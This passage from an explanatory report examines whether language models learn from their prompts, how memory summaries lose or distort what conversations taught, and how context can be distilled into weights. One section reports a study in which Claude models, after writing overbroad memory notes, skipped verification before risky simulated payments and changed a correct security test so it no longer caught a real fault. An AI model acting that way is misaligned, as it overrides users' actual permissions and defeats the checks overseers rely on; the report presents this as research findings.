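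Philosophers call the risk of drawing such boundaries too widely "cognitive bloat". To reduce it, Piredda requires the connection to be reliable and the system's own output to return to it as input. A chat-history summary can meet both requirements, and so can a lineage that hands its notes on. But if a lineage learns whenever a new release is better than the last, then so does a word processor whose makers fix the faults users complain about in the next version. De Houwer and Hughes apply their definition of learning even to groups, so this isn't a misuse of the word, but it makes the word much less informative. The secretary may want to know whether the notices will stay short after deleting the file, switching to another assistant or getting next year's model, and can't work this out from the claim that the lineage learns. The claim that the network and the file together learned the preference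 is more useful, because it suggests that the pleasantries will return if the file is deleted, and that the notices will stay short if the secretary moves the file to another model that can use it.

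## Whether context can teach what training did not

A file that records a preference for short notices works with almost any model, because almost any model can already write one. A file can also supply a fact that no model had from training, such as the day the engineer is coming to mend the boiler. Everyone in this dispute accepts both points, but they disagree about whether text in the prompt can give a model a rule, skill or concept that its training left out. Supporters of the learning view expect that it can, at least sometimes. Byrnes expects it to fail once the material is new and complicated enough, as with the linear algebra textbook.

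It is hard to test whether examples in a prompt teach a model something its training did not. Suppose a model gets 60% of some questions right with no examples in its prompt and 85% with twenty. The examples may have taught it the task, but the same gain could occur if they only showed which of several familiar tasks the tester meant, or how to write the answer (a scoring program that accepts only a 1 or a 0 gives no credit for a correct explanation). If the questions come from a published collection, the 25-point gain could also occur because the examples helped the model recall answers it memorised in training.

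### Memorised answers

Memorised answers are a real danger, as Golchin, Surdeanu and colleagues (2024) found with GPT-4 in *Memorization in In-Context Learning*. They took items from four published collections of labelled sentences and questions, cut each item in two at a random point, and asked GPT-4 to reproduce the second part exactly. Given "How many cubic feet of space does a", GPT-4 correctly supplied the rest word for word, "gallon of water occupy?"

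GPT-4 reproduced between 11% and 16.5% of the items exactly or almost exactly, depending on the collection, when the prompt contained no other items, and between 24% and 75% when it contained 100 or 200 others. Because those other items didn't contain the missing words, they only made GPT-4 more likely to produce text it had stored in its weights.

On three of the four collections, but not the fourth, GPT-4's accuracy at the real task, such as sorting questions by type, rose almost in step with the share of items it could reproduce. Each correlation rests on only five prompt lengths, and two things that both grow with the number of examples will correlate whether or not one causes the other. But GPT-4 also did better on the items it could reproduce than on those it couldn't, in nearly every comparison. So when a model of that period improved on a well-known test after seeing examples, the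 improvement alone was poor evidence that it had learned anything from them.

### Nine puzzles with made-up strings

De Wynter avoided the problem by using a program to generate new strings for nine puzzles. The models had to judge strings that no published collection contained. Many of the symbols were deliberate nonsense, and one puzzle used items such as "gfx", "ltintprk" and a shrugging face built from punctuation marks. De Wynter also gave 5% of the strings the wrong label, so a model that had learned the rule would score about 95%.

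The four models were GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5 MoE, all from 2023 and 2024. Their prompts held between 0 and 100 examples. Some prompts also described the rule, some told the model to write out its steps, and some gave only the examples. Each model made 1.89 million predictions.

| Puzzle | What the model has to work out | Best average for the models | Conventional program |
|---|---|---|---|
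| Pattern matching | Does the string contain "abcabb"? | 94% | 87% |
| Hamiltonian path | Does this route visit every point of a network once? | 89% | not tested |
| Vending machine, checking | Does the final balance fit the coins and purchases? | 81% | 84% |
| Parity | Is the number of zeros even? | 80% | 95% |
| Maze, completing | Do these moves join two parts of a path? | 77% | not tested |
| Stack | Do these additions and removals turn one string into another? | 73% | 72% |
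| Maze, solving | Do these moves lead from the start to the exit? | 63% | not tested |
| Reversal | Is the second half the first half backwards? | 61% | 72% |
| Vending machine, adding up | What is the final balance? | 16% | not tested |

The averages are for whichever kind of prompt and number of examples worked best. The conventional programs were simple methods such as nearest neighbours and decision trees. They trained on 2,000 examples, so the comparison favours them.

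About half the strings in the yes-or-no puzzles were "yes" cases, so guessing scores about 50%. By that standard, pattern matching was nearly solved, while 61% on reversal is not much better than guessing. In seven of the nine puzzles, the best average score came with 50 or 100 examples. This counts in favour of learning, because a description and a handful of examples should have been enough if the prompt only had to indicate a familiar task.

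De Wynter's results with random-word prompts support the same reading. These prompts replaced the description of the rule with random words, so the examples were the only useful guide. The models still reached 80% on parity and 92% on pattern matching, about the same as with a proper description. They got 51% on reversal.

Other results make the gains look less like learning. De Wynter counted an answer in the wrong format as wrong. In the maze-completing puzzle, average accuracy was 9% when the prompt contained only two examples and 77% when it contained only a hundred. Since guessing scores 50%, most of the early failures must have been answers the scoring program couldn't use, so much of the improvement came from picking up the answer format. When de Wynter excluded the unusable answers, the overall average for prompts with only examples rose from 43% to 53%.

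GPT-4o also did about as well when every example in the prompt had the same label. Given only examples, it averaged 48% with a single label and 47% with mixed labels. A learner trying to work out what separates "yes" strings from "no" strings should do much worse if it sees only one kind. These averages cover many puzzles and prompt lengths, so they could hide real learning in a few of them, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that the examples were generally teaching the rule.

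Accuracy also fell as the test strings became less like those in the examples. The fall was small on average, but nearly three times as steep when the prompt told the model to write out its steps as when it only described the task. De Wynter concludes that the models picked up statistical regularities in the examples, and so only partly met the paper's definition of learning. In the reversal puzzle, where the fall was worst, the average string grew from 86 characters to 567. Length might explain some of the fall, since even a person who knows what "backwards" means will make more mistakes reversing a longer string.

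The unevenness between puzzles is harder to excuse. The models' average scores on pattern matching and maze solving differed by 31 points, even though both belong to the simplest class of problem in the theory of computing, those that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can solve. A learner with a general way of finding the rules behind such problems should have done about equally well on both.

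These results come from models that are now old. Except when the prompt asked for written steps, they had to answer in at most three tokens, too few to work anything out. De Wynter excluded reasoning models, which are trained to write long reasoning before they answer, and predicts that they would do better but would still be uneven and lose accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of strings. Filbry and colleagues' test with invented proteins gives some reason to expect a large improvement, because written reasoning made the newer models' answers there almost exact. However, their prompts fully explained how the evidence worked, so those models had to apply a rule they had been given, while de Wynter's often had to find one.

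A further difficulty, which better models wouldn't remove, is that the models' training had already covered the ideas behind De Wynter's new strings. Even numbers, reversed strings and stacks appear in any introduction to computing.

### Rules that work only in some places

A model that has worked out a rule should apply it regardless of which words appear or where. Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Illusion or Algorithm?* using the Pythia models, with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and a few Llama models.

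In the easiest task, the prompt contained ten random tokens followed by a target token, then some unrelated tokens, then the same ten again. The model had to produce the target. Every Pythia model with at least 410 million parameters did so more than 98% of the time. Random sequences like these can't have been in the training text, so the models were not repeating something they had memorised.

The model did much worse on a slightly different task. Each example listed four random words and then repeated one of them, always from the same position. The model had to infer the position and copy the word in that position from a new set of four.

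| Position of the word to copy | Pythia, 12 billion parameters | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| First | 78% | 88% |
| Second | 22% | 40% |
| Third | 30% | 34% |
| Last | 90% | 99% |

Picking one of the four words at random would score 25%. Anyone who understood the rule "copy the word in this position" would find the second word almost as easy as the first. The models seem to have had something more like a tendency to copy from the ends of a list. The examples could bring out this tendency but couldn't easily extend it to the middle.

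The plain copying task had a similar weakness. Models copied tokens that are rare in ordinary text less reliably, although the rule "repeat what came next last time" does not depend on how common a token is. Niu and colleagues tracked this gap through the Pythia models' training and found that it shrank early and then levelled off.

They conclude that learning from a prompt is more than memory but falls short of running a clean algorithm. That seems right for these models, the largest of which has 12 billion parameters. A current assistant could probably copy the second word of a list without trouble. Even for newer models, though, success on one version of a task doesn't show that the model is using the rule, and testers need to rearrange the task before they claim that it is.

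### A model from before computers

A proper test of Byrnes's claim requires a model whose training left out a whole subject. Removing linear algebra from modern web text would be a huge job, because traces of it are everywhere. It would be easier to train a model only on old books, since they contain nothing about subjects invented after they were written.

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe training a 13-billion-parameter model on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and court decisions. That was before digital computers existed and about sixty years before the programming language Python. The researchers put a few randomly chosen Python functions in the prompt and asked the model to write new ones for problems from HumanEval, a standard test that gives each function's name and a description of what it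 should do.

They ran the test on a series of these "vintage" models and, for comparison, on modern models with the same architecture. The full-size talkie has a modern twin trained with the same amount of computing. The twin was also trained on 260 billion tokens of text, but from the web, according to its download page, talkie-lm's *talkie-web-13b-base*. Web text includes a lot of code, so the gap between the twins' results gives a rough idea of how much a model gains from training on code.

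The score was pass@100, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in 100 attempts. If a model has probability $p$ of solving a certain problem on any one attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of solving it at least once is

$$1 - (1 - p)^{100}.$$

For $p = 1\%$ this is about 63%, and even for $p = 0.1\%$ it is nearly 10%. The measure is good for detecting a faint ability, but badly misleading about whether the model could write a program when asked.

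Even by this generous measure, the vintage models did far worse than the modern ones. They improved slowly but steadily with more training compute. All their correct programs were either single lines, such as one that adds two inputs, or small changes to programs already in the prompt.

The most interesting success involves a cipher. The prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, going back to "a" after "z". With the letters numbered from 0 to 25, encoding and decoding are

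$$e(x) = (x + 5) \bmod 26, \qquad d(x) = (x - 5) \bmod 26.$$

The model had to write the decoder. It did so correctly by copying the encoder and changing only a plus sign to a minus sign.

Levine and colleagues say this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. If so, the model may have got that understanding from its training rather than the prompt, since people were using ciphers and undoing addition with subtraction long before 1931. The prompt added the notation, and the model connected an old idea with a new way of writing it down, which is more than copying. The result could also be luck, because a model that copied the encoder with a small random change each time might well produce the minus sign once in a hundred attempts. One could check by asking for a function that shifts the letters five places further and seeing whether the minus sign appears only when the task is to decode.

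This experiment is the closest one here to the linear algebra case, because an entire subject was missing from training and the model had to pick it up from its prompt. But the prompt held only a few sample functions, while Byrnes imagined whole textbooks with explanations and exercises. The successful programs needed only one or two ideas at a time, and Byrnes predicts trouble when many new concepts depend on one another. Byrnes would expect the model to succeed with one-line programs and fail beyond them, but one would expect the same of any weak model given a handful of examples. A clever person from 1930 who saw only those functions might not get much further.

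The comparison with modern twins is also flawed because software transcribed talkie's training text from scans of old pages and made many mistakes. In a separate experiment, Levine and colleagues found that models trained on text from conventional scanning software learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same pages. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%. Poor text may therefore explain some of the gap on the Python test, but it can't easily explain all of it, because talkie did about as well as its twin on basic language understanding and work with numbers.

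Some later text also got through the filter. An earlier version with 7 billion parameters could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list New Deal laws, and the 13-billion version has some information about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the war. Given these leaks, Levine and colleagues go too far in calling vintage models "contamination-free by construction". An old book with an introduction from 1950 would explain talkie's information about Germany without exposing it to any Python, but a misdated modern document could contain anything, including code. Still, the programs were so simple that the training data probably contained little code, if any.

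(The version of talkie that chats is less suitable for such tests. Its later training used Claude models to judge its replies and to hold conversations with it, and this brought in modern habits. The 7-billion version came out of that stage writing in bulleted lists.)

Testing a larger model would show whether the slow improvement continues. In April 2026 the team hoped to release one at the level of GPT-3 that summer, and thought there was enough old text to train one at the level of the original ChatGPT. They had probably not released a larger model by September. The 13-billion-parameter talkie was the largest vintage model that *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) compared in June, and *Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark of how well models represent the past, still used it in September.

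If there is a model that was trained without any Python, the obvious experiment is to put a Python textbook in its prompt and set it the exercises chapter by chapter. On Byrnes's account, its scores should collapse as the chapters build on earlier ones. If they fell only gently, and rose when the model got more chapters to read, that would be strong evidence that a prompt can teach a subject. The model would need a much longer context window than the original GPT-3, which had room for only a few pages.

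### What new proofs add

In 2026 AI systems proved mathematical results that nobody had proved before. An open problem has one great advantage over HumanEval or a collection of labelled sentences as evidence about learning. No training text contains the solution, so the model can't have memorised the whole proof, however much it remembers about the field.

A long proof also relies on the context in a way that a three-token answer doesn't. The model writes down lemmas, special cases and failed approaches, and its later steps depend on them. On page 40 it can use a result that it proved on page 10 and didn't learn in training.

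Many of these proofs may still be new combinations of old material. But most human proofs also consist of familiar steps when broken down far enough, and we don't usually conclude that the mathematician found out nothing.

Byrnes's position is safer, because a proof can settle an old question with definitions that have been in textbooks for decades. A proof would count against his position if it introduced a new kind of object, defined others in terms of it, and then used them all for many pages as easily as familiar ones. Mathematicians who read the proofs can judge how many do this.

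Training also gave the models more than facts. A model from 2023, given the same problem and as much room to write, would presumably have made no progress. The newer models had different weights, and their training had taught them, among other things, to make good use of a long piece of their own work. So even where the context supplied the decisive lemma, the skill of finding and using lemmas came from training. If the developers also trained a model on its attempts at the problem, or on similar practice problems, some of what it found would have gone into the weights during the project.

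Developers could measure how much the context contributed at a particular step. Let $x$ be the problem, $w$ the model's written work up to some point and $\ell$ the lemma that came next. They could run the model many times with and without the earlier work, and compare

$$p_\theta(\ell \mid x, w) \quad \text{with} \quad p_\theta(\ell \mid x).$$

If the model almost never finds the lemma when given only the problem, then the earlier pages enabled it to do so, but if it often finds the lemma that way, its training was already enough.

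That wouldn't show whether the model had mastered any new concepts in those pages. To test that, the developers could take a proof that introduces several new concepts, give its definitions and main results to the same model in a new chat, and give it new problems to solve about them. This would be close to the linear algebra experiment, except that the model would have written the textbook itself.

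## Whether a summary keeps what the conversation taught

Even if a conversation can teach a model something, the next chat often gets only a summary of that conversation. Patel taught a model the style of an essay by rewriting one of its paragraphs, and expected summaries to preserve that sort of thing poorly.

### When a summary is good enough

Let $h$ be the full transcript of the earlier chats, $s$ the summary and $x$ a new request. The summary is sufficient for that request if

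$$p(y \mid s, x) = p(y \mid h, x)$$

for every possible reply $y$. The model then answers from the summary exactly as it would have answered from the transcript. Statisticians use the word in much the same way. To estimate how biased a coin is, you need the number of heads and tosses but not their order, so the two numbers are sufficient.

Whether a summary is sufficient depends on the request. "Prefers short notices, date first, no pleasantries" may be all the model needs to write the bicycle notice, but it won't help if the secretary asks what date was in the boiler notice.

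Summarising can't add information about the user, because the process that writes the summary has only the chats to go on. If $Y$ is the reply the user would actually want, then

$$I(Y; s \mid x) \le I(Y; h \mid x),$$

where $I$ measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. This is the data-processing inequality, which Colaco and Lahjouji (2026), in *What to Keep, What to Forget*, apply to everything from the KV cache to an agent's notes. The summarising model does bring general knowledge from its training, and could guess that a housing cooperative has elderly residents. But it would guess the same about any cooperative, and a model reading the transcript could guess it too.

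The inequality limits what an ideal reader could get out of a text. Real models miss things in long transcripts, so a summary can still lead to better replies.

A true summary can still lose some of what the conversation taught. In the earlier calculation, three corrections raised the probability that the user wanted terse prose from 0.10 to 0.88. If the summary mentions only one of them, the model that reads it raises the probability only to about 0.31.

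| What the summary contains | Probability that the user wants terse prose | Chance that the next draft is short |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about style | 0.10 | 28% |
| One correction | 0.31 | 43% |
| All three corrections | 0.88 | 86% |
| "The user wants terse prose" | 0.99 | 94% |

In this calculation only the number of corrections matters, so a summary saying that the user asked three times for terser prose would do as well as the corrections themselves. The last row assumes that the model treats a flat statement that the user wants terse prose as a thousand times more likely to describe a user who does than one who doesn't. That summary isn't sufficient either, because it makes the model more confident than the conversation justified without adding any information about the user.

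### What drops out

Whoever writes a summary has to choose what to keep before knowing what the user will ask. Suppose a transcript contains twelve facts, the summary has room for four, and the user is equally likely to ask about any of them. The summary will answer a third of the questions. A search of the transcript after the user asks has to find only one fact, so a good search could answer all of them.

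Memory systems keep plain facts fairly often. In *Memory Tax*, He, Zhoubian and colleagues (2026) sampled facts from raw histories and looked for them in the stores that several memory systems built. MemoryOS kept 98% of them without loss, PlugMem 80% and Memory-R2 73%. A system can also keep a fact in a vaguer form. *MemFail* (2026), a test for such systems, counts a change from "sushi" to "Asian food" as an error.

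Stated preferences are easy to keep in a summary because they're already short sentences about the user, but examples and tone are harder. The line "date first, no pleasantries" leaves out the fourth boiler draft, which showed the tone this secretary accepts in a notice. It also leaves out the reason for the preference, that people read the notice while waiting for a lift. If the summary included that reason, the model could infer that a letter to the insurers can be longer.

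A summary can easily leave out failed attempts too, although they teach a lot. *LongMemEval-V2* (Wu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) contains questions about what an experienced user of certain websites would know, and many of the answers appear only in records of failed attempts. *Harness the Memory* (2026) notes that one existing test of learning from stored examples uses only correct examples, so it can't show whether a system learns from its own mistakes.

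Models that rewrite instructions also tend to make them generic, which Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) call "brevity bias" in *Agentic Context Engineering*. They cite earlier work in which repeated attempts to improve a prompt for writing software tests kept producing lines like "Create unit tests to ensure methods behave as expected", which is correct advice that any programmer would already know.

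### A passing remark becomes a rule

Summaries can also include claims that the conversation doesn't support. *MemBubble* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks once for code in ANSI C, an old standard version of C. The stored memory then records that the user prefers C examples in that version.

In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) had five Claude models do small programming chores, such as deleting an out-of-date to-do file. When a model asked for confirmation, the simulated user replied with something like "you don't need to keep asking me", and the model wrote a note for later sessions. Depending on the model, 69% to 94% of the notes stated a standing rule. In an audit of 599 notes, 93% were broader than the user's instruction.

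A small formal example shows why this matters. Suppose acting without asking is right only in the original situation $c_0$. An agent that follows its notes to the letter makes no mistakes if the note includes that condition. If the note leaves it out, the agent acts wrongly at a rate of

$$P(x \neq c_0),$$

the share of later situations that differ from the first. If clean-up chores make up one task in twenty, that is 95%.

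Liang and colleagues then gave the models risky simulated tasks in new sessions, such as sending a large payment to an unverified account. Without memory, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 skipped the necessary check less than 1% of the time. When the models had their own notes, Sonnet skipped it 66% to 81% of the time, depending on the set of tasks, and Opus 35% to 58%. With the raw transcript instead of the notes, the two models skipped it 10% to 60% of the time.

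The notes did more harm than the transcripts, but the transcripts also did harm, even though they showed exactly what the user had allowed. Some of the overgeneralising happens when the model reads, and a better summary wouldn't prevent that.

In another experiment, the models spent ten sessions updating out-of-date tests for software that worked, then met a correct test that had caught a real security fault. With its own notes, Claude Sonnet 5 changed the test in 82% of cases so that it no longer caught the fault, compared with 1% with the transcripts and 3% without memory.

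Liang and colleagues designed these tasks to bring out harmful behaviour, and almost all the models came from one company, so the rates are weak evidence about ordinary use. The secretary's risk is milder. A note that should have applied only to notices beside a lift might lead to a letter of condolence with the funeral date at the top and no kind words.

### The same questions with and without the history

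To find out what a summary loses, researchers can ask a model the same questions with the full history, with a stored memory and with neither. *LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of the first two conditions, run in August 2024. For each of 97 questions, people typed three to six chats into ChatGPT, which at the time relied on saved memories, and then asked the question in a new session. ChatGPT running on GPT-4o answered 58% correctly, while GPT-4o with all the chats in its prompt answered 92% correctly. ChatGPT tended to overwrite important details as the chats went on.

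He and colleagues made a fuller comparison with a 2026 model, GPT-5.6 Luna. They tested eleven memory systems, which turn chats into forms such as summaries, lists of facts and linked records, and a plain search of the old text, repeated once if necessary. The scores are the percentages of answers that another model judged correct.

| What the model received | LongMemEval | PersonaMem-v2 | MINT-Eval |
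|---|---|---|---|
| No history | 17.6 | 28.5 | 8.5 |
| Full history | 84.0 | 43.6 | 39.7 |
| Results of a plain search | 90.0 | 48.4 | 34.5 |
| One of eleven memory systems | 63.0 to 84.0 | 38.2 to 45.9 | 22.9 to 38.4 |
| Only the relevant passages | 92.8 | 69.7 | not tested |

Even the worst memory system was much better than no memory. But none beat plain search on the first two tests, although most cost more to run. Two systems did beat it on MINT-Eval, which has more complex questions. In 2024, Wu, Wang and colleagues had similarly found that replacing chats with summaries or extracted facts generally made answers worse, but that extracted facts helped with questions that drew on several chats. A memory system can apparently combine some of the information from different chats before a question is asked.

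On PersonaMem-v2, the relevant passages alone gave 69.7%, while the full history, which included those passages, gave only 43.6%. A summary could therefore fail the equality test for sufficiency by producing better answers than the transcript. In practice, it makes more sense to compare the replies a model gives from a summary with the best replies it can give from any selection of the old text.

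He and colleagues traced some of the losses to facts that were still in the store but hard to find because the system had split them up, reworded them or mixed them with other material. A product that puts its whole summary in every prompt avoids that problem, but it still lacks any facts that were left out of the summary.

These tests mostly measure recall. *Beyond Recall* (2026) points out that every answer in LongMemEval is a fact stated explicitly in the chats. Two of OpenAI's three goals for ChatGPT's memory, carrying facts forward and keeping them current, also concern recall.

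The secretary's case is closer to the third goal, following preferences. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) tested how well assistants adapt to the way people like to work with them, using four users and four models. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average score rose slightly, from about 3.1 without memory to 3.5 with notes kept in files. The notes lowered the score in three of the sixteen pairings of user and model.

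Even a perfect record would leave some of the shortfall. In *Towards Natural Personalization* (2026), models that had the users' original statements in the prompt still did worse at extending a preference to a new kind of case than at applying it when the original case came up again.

### Stored experience and skill

Tests of skill measure whether a model does a task better after earlier attempts at similar ones. Memory can help. In *MUSE-Autoskill* (2026), an agent solved 48 of 100 tasks at the first attempt when it treated each task separately, and 64 when it could use notes from earlier tasks of the same type.

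*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared written notes with the raw record, which the previous experiment didn't do. One test was ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks such as cleaning an object and putting it away. GPT-5.4-mini succeeded 54% of the time without memory and 90% with records of past runs in its prompt. When other methods turned such runs into written lessons, it succeeded between 58% and 85% of the time. On a second test, about everyday apps, the differences were smaller and written lessons sometimes worked better than the records.

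LongMemEval-V2 also supports keeping raw records. A coding agent that searched the records, stored as files, for each question answered 72.5% of questions correctly. The best existing search method tested scored 48.5%, and the paper's own search method, which combined raw observations with written notes on strategy, scored 57.8%. But reading files is slow. An ordinary coding agent without the paper's additions scored 69.3% and took about three minutes per question, which few people would accept from a chat assistant.

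### Rewriting the same summary many times

Many products write each new summary partly from the old one. If every rewrite keeps a given detail with probability $r$, the chance that the detail survives $n$ rewrites is

$$r^n.$$

If a detail has a chance $r = 0.98$ of surviving each rewrite and the summary is rewritten daily, the detail has a 55% chance of lasting 30 days and a 13% chance of lasting 100. These estimates are probably too low for some details and too high for others, since a summariser that kept the user's profession yesterday will most likely keep it today.

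Colaco and Lahjouji tested repeated summarising with a model of 1.5 billion parameters. The model read a long document in pieces, periodically replaced its notes with a new summary, and then had to recall twelve facts. It recalled between 33% and 56% of them, and did worst when it summarised most often. When it kept all the pieces and looked up the right one for each question, it recalled about 95%. A current assistant would write far better summaries than this small model, so the direction of the result matters more than the numbers.

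A summary can also lose most of its content in a single rewrite. Zhang, Hu and colleagues observed this, which they call "context collapse", in a model that kept a growing list of lessons about using apps and rewrote the whole list at each step. At step 60 the list held 18,282 tokens and the model's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step the model cut the list to 122 tokens, and its accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it scored with no list.

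Their remedy is to store each lesson as a separate item. A model proposes new items, and ordinary code adds them to the list and removes near-duplicates, so no model ever rewrites everything. On the app tasks this raised average accuracy from 42.4% to 59.5%, compared with 51.9% for the method that had collapsed. (Anthropic's switch from a daily summary to separately saved topics is a change of the same kind.)

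The remedy depends on good feedback. On the app tasks, the model could see whether its code had worked. When it labelled terms in financial documents without such feedback, its accuracy fell from 70.7% to 67.3%. When the researchers supplied the correct answers after each attempt, its accuracy rose to 76.7%. The secretary gives fairly good feedback by accepting or rejecting every draft.

Storing lessons as separate items doesn't solve the whole problem. Zhang, Lin and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 on puzzles in which it had to work out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. After 400 steps, its accuracy was 43.2% when it rewrote its lessons in place and 50.0% when it could only add new ones. Accuracy reached 70.0% when the model also couldn't see its old lessons while writing new ones, which suggests that early mistakes had been shaping later lessons. With the raw solutions and no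 lessons, the model scored 76.6%.

In one test, GPT-5.4 worked through 19 puzzles that it could solve without memory, updating its lessons after each one with the correct solutions available. After ten rounds it solved only about 53% of them. Lessons written in one go from all the solutions didn't lower its success rate. A follow-up on 33 puzzles gives a more cautious estimate, because GPT-5.4 couldn't reliably solve all of them to begin with. Its average success per attempt fell from 58.5% without memory to 38.5% after ten rounds.

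Scores usually rose and then fell. Claude Sonnet 5, which was free to edit and delete its own notes, went from 40% without memory to a peak of 58%, then fell to 48%, which was still better than having no notes. GPT-5.5 went from 78% without memory to 80%, then fell to 68%, which was worse than having no notes.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues found that the lessons often lost the conditions under which they applied, or mixed up different kinds of puzzle. Preferences could drift similarly. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes, as an illustration rather than an experimental result, a mild preference that grows stronger with each rewrite until the assistant does something the user never wanted.

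### What this means for Patel's lost paragraphs

Patel was right to distrust summaries. Lessons written down in words often lost what made the original experience useful, and repeated rewriting made them worse. These results fit well with Patel's complaint that Claude Code undid an improvement because the summary left out the reason for it.

But the raw records that did so much better are also text. GPT-5.4-mini rose from 54% to 90% on household tasks without any change to its weights. If Patel's next session had opened with the bad paragraph and Patel's rewrite, the model might have started the new essay better. Patel's saxophone story, in which each pupil gets only written notes, is a fair analogy for summaries. A pupil who could also hear recordings of every earlier lesson would be somewhat better off, at least if they could already play.

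The experiments don't show that raw records would preserve a feel for an audience. Their tasks have answers a program can check, and a solved puzzle contains everything needed to see why the solution is right. A rewritten paragraph shows what Patel chose but not the alternatives Patel rejected. If those never appeared in the chat, neither a summary nor the transcript could preserve them.

Patel could find out by starting several new essays in three ways, with a summary of the last session, with only the rewritten paragraphs from it, and with the full transcript. Patel would rate the openings without knowing which method produced each one. If the transcript produced good openings and the summary bad ones, the problem would be the summary. If all three produced bad openings, better summaries wouldn't help.

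## Whether the change can outlast the text

Even a complete transcript helps only while it is in the prompt. The secretary's corrections can outlast the text that records them only if training changes the model's weights to reflect them, and chat-history features don't include that training.

### Training a model to do without its prompt

Context distillation trains a model to behave as if a text were in its prompt when it isn't. The model with the text is the teacher, and a copy without it is the student. To distil the secretary's summary, an engineer would first have a language model write a few hundred requests, such as ones for notices about bicycle storage, recycling and a broken door. The teacher would answer each request with the summary in its prompt. The student would get the same requests without the summary. Training would adjust the student's weights until it gave the teacher's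 replies about the same probabilities as the teacher did, and the engineer could then delete the summary.

Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, write the goal as

$$\min_{\theta_c}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(y \mid c, x)\,\big\|\,p_{\theta_c}(y \mid x)\big)\Big].$$

Here $c$ is the summary and $\theta$ the teacher's weights, which stay fixed. The student's weights $\theta_c$ start out equal to $\theta$ and then change. The average runs over the requests $x$. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how badly the student's probabilities $q$ match the teacher's probabilities $p$:

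$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_y p(y)\,\ln\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}.$$

It is zero when the two agree exactly. For a rough example, count only two kinds of reply, short and long. In the earlier calculation, a summary saying that the user wants terse prose gave a 94% chance that the next draft would be short, against 28% without it. Before training, the loss is therefore

$$0.94 \ln\frac{0.94}{0.28} + 0.06 \ln\frac{0.06}{0.72} \approx 0.99.$$

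If training raises the student's chance of writing a short draft to 90%, the loss falls to about 0.01.

Charakorn and colleagues warn that a student trained on a single request may overfit to it. A student trained only on notices might also write terse letters of condolence, because the loss would not penalize terseness there. The engineer should include some requests where the summary should not affect the teacher's answer.

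The student also copies the teacher's mistakes. If the summary left out why the secretary wants short notices, the new weights will lack the reason too. Distilling the full transcript might preserve more, but only what the teacher uses when it reads the transcript.

### A network that produces the weight change

Distilling a text in this way requires generating many replies and running many training steps, so it is too slow and takes too much compute to repeat after every chat. Charakorn and colleagues, most of them at the company Sakana AI, trained a second network to distill a text in a single pass.

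Their method leaves the original weights alone and adds an adapter, a small correction to some of the model's matrices, in a form called LoRA:

$$W' = W + \alpha B A .$$

If $W$ has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it holds 16 million numbers. With $B$ 4,000 by 8 and $A$ 8 by 4,000, the adapter holds only 64,000. The second network, a "hypernetwork", takes in a text $c$ and outputs the adapter, so the adapted model has the weights

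$$\theta_c = \theta + H_\phi(c).$$

The researchers trained the hypernetwork's own weights $\phi$ on many different texts, using the distillation loss above. After that, a new text needs only a pass through the hypernetwork.

They tested it on a Gemma model with two billion parameters that can read about 8,000 tokens. In one test they hid a four-digit number in a long stretch of filler, made an adapter from the whole text, and asked the model for the number without showing it the text. Accuracy was close to perfect up to about 40,000 tokens, although the hypernetwork had trained on texts of at most 256 tokens. The model needed more than 12 gigabytes of extra memory to reply with 128,000 tokens of filler in its prompt, but less than 50 megabytes with an adapter.

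Storing one number is easy, however. On SQuAD, a collection of questions about short passages, the adapted model reached 82.5% of the score it got with the passage in its prompt, using adapters that each took less than a second to make. Over several such tests, scores fell about as much as they did when other software cut the passage to 40% of its length. An adapter made this way can lose information much as a summary does, and nobody can read it to see what is missing.

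The adapter also has features of both learning and conditioning. Like the KV cache, it depends only on the text and some fixed weights. But the model keeps using the information after someone deletes the text, so the adapter meets this report's definition of durable learning. A company could get a similar effect by saving the KV cache and deleting the text. The adapter leaves the original weights unchanged, so removing it restores the old model.

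### What new training does to old training

One adapter for one document is enough if the document never changes. But the secretary keeps chatting, and the model has to take in this week's corrections without losing last week's. Neural networks are bad at this because training on something new can destroy what they learned before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

Training a model on a new example can make it wrong about an old one, as a model with two weights shows. Suppose the model computes $w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$ and both weights are 1, so it correctly answers 2 for the input $(1, 1)$. Someone then trains it to answer 3 for the input $(1, 0)$. The error on that example depends only on $w_1$, so gradient descent moves $w_1$ to 3 and leaves $w_2$ at 1. The model now answers 4 for the old input. Weights of 3 and −1 would give the right answer to both, but training on the new example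 alone would not produce them.

Training on the old example along with the new one would fix this, but requires keeping the old example. The problem also would not have arisen if the old input had been $(0, 1)$, because the two examples would then have depended on different weights.

Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consolidating Language Models*, measured the effect on a 7-billion-parameter model that took in 100 SQuAD passages one after another. They trained the model to choose which of its 28 layers to update for each passage, up to ten at a time. The reward for a choice was

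$$r = u - \lambda f,$$

where $u$ is how well the updated model answers questions about the new passage, $f$ is how much worse it has become on the earlier ones, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for forgetting. They compared this with SEAL, an existing method that trains a model on implications drawn from each passage. None of the models saw the passages when they answered.

| Method | Correct just after each passage | Correct after all 100 |
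|---|---|---|
| No training | 28.2% | 28.2% |
| All passages trained together | 26.5% | 26.5% |
| SEAL, one passage at a time | 13.7% | 1.3% |
| Chosen layers, no penalty for forgetting | 34.3% | 14.6% |
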